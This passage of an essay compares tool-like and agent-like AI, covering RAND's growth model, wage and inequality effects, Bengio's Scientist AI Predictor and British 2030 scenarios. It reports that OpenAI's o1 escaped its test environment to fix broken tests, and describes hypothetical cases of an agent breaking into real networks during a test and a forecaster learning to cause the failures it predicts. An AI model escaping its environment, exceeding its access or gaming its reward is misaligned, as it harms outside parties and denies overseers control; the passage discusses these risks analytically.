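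Yudkowsky argued in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky that most software already acts without human approval. A car, for example, corrects a skid without first showing the driver a proposal. He also doubted that people could check a very capable tool's advice. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. Approval then adds little unless a laboratory tests the protein, which takes even longer than a human review.

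The technological argument applies even without time pressure. A medical trial that analyzes results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. In the same way, an agent that chooses its own experiments can learn more from less data than a tool that must use whatever data people supply. Branwen adds that an agent could always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool.

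That is true, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. Many of Branwen's examples concern choices inside a program, such as which parts of an image to examine closely. A tool can make those choices too and still leave every decision to a person. It can even recommend an experiment for people to carry out. The agent's remaining advantage is then largely that it doesn't have to wait for people, which is the economic argument again.

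It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent by running it in a loop with access to other software, and a tool might even recommend this. The essay *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that must find the best plan for using its owner's resources, which include the tool itself. If a company asks how to run a warehouse at the lowest cost, the correct answer may be to let the AI run it. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI systems also behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

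Governments can do more about the economics than about the technology. A law can make the slower hospital as profitable as the faster one and punish people who use the loop, but it can't make a tool learn as quickly as an agent or stop the loop from working.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the American research organization RAND, estimated how much economic growth a society would give up by using only tools. In the study's Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces them. In its Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person and can multiply. The two economies produce output (Y) as follows:

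Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

K is physical capital, A is technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. The number of human workers grows by less than 1 percent a year in both worlds, but companies can add agents as fast as they can buy computers.

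In the model, technology improves through research, and new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. A tool makes a human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, while an agent does the work of 1 to 20 researchers. Society spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP on computing hardware, whose price falls by 15 percent a year. Starting in a year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also let the number of agents grow faster than the stock of hardware. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time with different values for the uncertain quantities.

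| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (Tool World = 1) | | 1.00 | 3.55 |

A few runs with explosive growth account for much of the difference in 2045. At the median growth rates, Agent World would end up about 65 percent larger than Tool World, rather than three and a half times as large. Tool World grew faster in 2 percent of the runs, those in which agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

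The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing can support, a number Sytsma classes as "highly speculative" and varies by a factor of 1,000. It also depends heavily on the share of researchers that are agents. Economies where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers gain little over Tool World, while those where they make up at least 90 percent grow at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045. If that is right, a society could not get most of the benefit by allowing only a few agents into its laboratories.

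The model probably undervalues tools because it assumes they raise output only by helping researchers. A tool that lets an accountant finish sooner, for example, has no direct effect on GDP in the model. The study cites evidence that AI tools make people in a range of occupations 14 to 60 percent more productive. If every worker gained that much, output in the Tool World equation would immediately rise by 9 to 36 percent, compared with 3 percent after twenty years in the model. This would narrow the gap with Agent World but not close it in the average run.

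Tool World is also more restrictive than Petrini and Erkers's scenario, which includes robot fleets and automated factories. In the RAND model, machines that replace workers belong to Agent World. The loss from choosing their scenario is therefore likely to be smaller than the difference between RAND's two worlds.

### Wages and the distribution of income

Sytsma did not estimate wages or how people would share the income. In the model, 35 percent of income always goes to the owners of capital and the rest to labor, but in Agent World "labor" includes the agents, whose earnings would go to their owners.

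The equation shows how growth could leave workers worse off. Suppose agents increase the total labor supply tenfold while capital and technology stay the same, and employers pay people according to what an additional worker produces. Output rises to about 4.5 times its previous level, but wages fall by 55 percent. More investment and better technology would then push wages up again, so workers could end up richer or poorer than they started.

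Owning agents could also give people power over those who have none. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes how people may differ in whether they have agents, how good those agents are and how many they have. Agents can compete directly with one another on their owners' behalf. For instance, a landlord with a hundred agents could contest every repair bill, while a tenant without one would have to answer each letter personally.

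### A country that holds back alone

The RAND model contains only one economy, so it can't show how two rivals would affect each other. If two countries started with equal economies and grew at the median rates for Tool World and Agent World, the Agent World country's economy would be 65 percent larger by 2045. That country could spend much more on its military than its rival without taxing its citizens more heavily. Sytsma expects that such a divergence could shift global power, but the model leaves out trade, the spread of technology and war. The Tool World country might be able to buy its rival's new medicines and machines, or the rival might refuse to sell them.

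In most runs, Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull clearly ahead. A country that held back would therefore have some time to see whether its rival's agents worked and were safe before deciding whether to follow. But by then it would have fewer computers and less experience with agents, and the model does not show how quickly it could catch up.

Sytsma calculated that starting the multiplication of agents a year earlier is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the model's median case, so even a temporary pause is costly. For Tool World to be the better choice through 2045, its unmodeled benefits, such as safety, would need to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

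Sytsma describes the threshold through 2045 as relatively modest, because preventing human extinction would be worth far more. The model assumes that developers have already made agents safe and that displaced workers move smoothly into other activities, and it has no explicit limit on electricity. The estimate is therefore an upper range for what agents could add. Someone who thinks agents carry a serious risk of catastrophe could accept all the figures and still prefer tools.

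### Unreliable agents and rules that favor tools

An agent is worth less to users who can't trust it. Suppose an agent saves a company $50 on each task but causes $10,000 of damage once in every 100 tasks. The damage averages $100 a task, so the company would do better with a tool that saves only $20. But if the agent's error rate falls to one in 1,000, the damage averages $10 and the agent saves a net $40 a task, twice as much as the tool. Distrust can therefore protect the market for tools only while agents remain unreliable and the companies using them pay for the damage.

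Sometimes the damage would affect outsiders. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills and tells it that the network is simulated, but the test is accidentally connected to the internet. If the agent ignores signs that its targets are real, it could break into another company's computers. A person who had to approve each connection to an outside system might notice the mistake before the agent broke in.

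Rules such as strict liability for the most autonomous systems can also change what is profitable. Sytsma (2025) suggests in *Managing AI's Economic Future* that governments could steer automation through taxes, professional standards and labor organizations, without necessarily creating new restrictions. For example, if a medical board required a doctor's signature on every prescription, no hospital in its jurisdiction could gain customers by leaving the doctor out. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

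### Bengio's Scientist AI

Better tools would also reduce the incentive to use agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It would help scientists with research, check the actions that agents propose, and help researchers build more intelligent AI safely. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, is developing the system.

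Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could also design good experiments by calculating probabilities, without an agent. This answers part of Branwen's technological argument, because the tool could work out which data would be most useful even if people had to collect them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the central component, the Predictor, would work. The system first labels its data. If someone writes online that a mushroom is safe to eat, the system records as fact only that the person wrote this. The Predictor then uses all its evidence to estimate the probability that the mushroom is safe. A second component proposes explanations for the claim, such as that the writer confused two species, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. This is intended to teach the system to explain what people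 say rather than imitate them, so that it doesn't pick up their goals.

Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose developers train a system to forecast bank failures and reward it whenever a published forecast comes true. An alarming forecast can make a bank fail by causing customers to withdraw their money, so the system could learn to cause failures instead of predicting them. To avoid this, the Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of past data, where its forecasts can't change the outcome.

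The Predictor leaves any actions to separate software that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor first estimates the patch's likely benefits and harms. The separate software blocks an action or answer when the estimated risk is too far above the risk of doing nothing.

Bengio and colleagues also proved a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

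probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible Predictors are grouped by their training scores. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. With hypothetical values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a million. The 2026 paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards the consequences of an answer. The proof does not establish either value. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the researchers have proposed experiments to test their assumptions.

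The design was still incomplete in July 2026. The paper listed requirements for labeling data but gave no finished method. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

The Predictor could fail even if the proof is correct. It might underestimate a danger that is missing from its data, or a user might ask it for help with a crime. Its explanations might also be incomplete because it can't express some of its knowledge in words. The proof does not address the first two problems and only partly solves the third. *AI Safety* therefore recommends combining the Predictor with independent checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the more basic objection that if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent it supervises, it is unclear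 why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all.

One possible answer is that the agent is faster or more convenient, which brings back the economic argument. A company could ask the Predictor which of a hundred actions would most likely increase its profits, carry out the best one and repeat this every minute. The company would then have built an agent around a component with no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't rule out such uses. A good guardrail would also make agents more trustworthy, and so more attractive to buyers. Scientist AI may therefore make a world with agents safer without making the Tool AI scenario more likely.

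### Agents and human oversight in 2026

Tool AI would have to compete with agents that already exist. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) says that AI systems "already operate with high autonomy" and surpass experts in certain domains. It cites measurements by the research group METR of the software tasks that leading models can complete without help about half the time. In March 2024, these were tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. By February 2026, they were tasks that take 12 hours. An agent that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work, and most office work is harder to check than software.

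The Government Office for Science describes five possible futures for 2030 without estimating how likely each is. In "Augmented Growth", AI can do most tasks a remote worker could do, but people stay involved in most tasks. Laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power limit automation. Unemployment is stable and wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s, although many workers lose skills and can't do their jobs when the AI fails.

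AI has more autonomy in the British scenario, "Augmented Growth", than it would in a Tool AI society. People set goals and review results, but they direct teams of agents that can work alone on tasks that would take an experienced person a month. A manager may see only the finished project, whereas a doctor in Petrini and Erkers's scenario decides on each treatment.

"Transformation Economy" has the same level of AI capability but a very different result. Companies remove people from most cognitive work, and those who still approve major decisions override the AI less and less often. Falling wages reduce spending in Britain, and much of the profit goes abroad. These effects cancel almost all of the economic growth expected from AI. This seriously challenges the RAND model's assumption of a smooth transition, at least for a country that uses agents but doesn't own the companies that make them.

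The two British scenarios suggest that capable agents alone would not end human involvement. But the Government Office for Science warns that the conditions keeping people involved in "Augmented Growth" may not last through the 2030s. The shortage of computing power seems especially unlikely to last, because companies would have a strong incentive to build more data centers.
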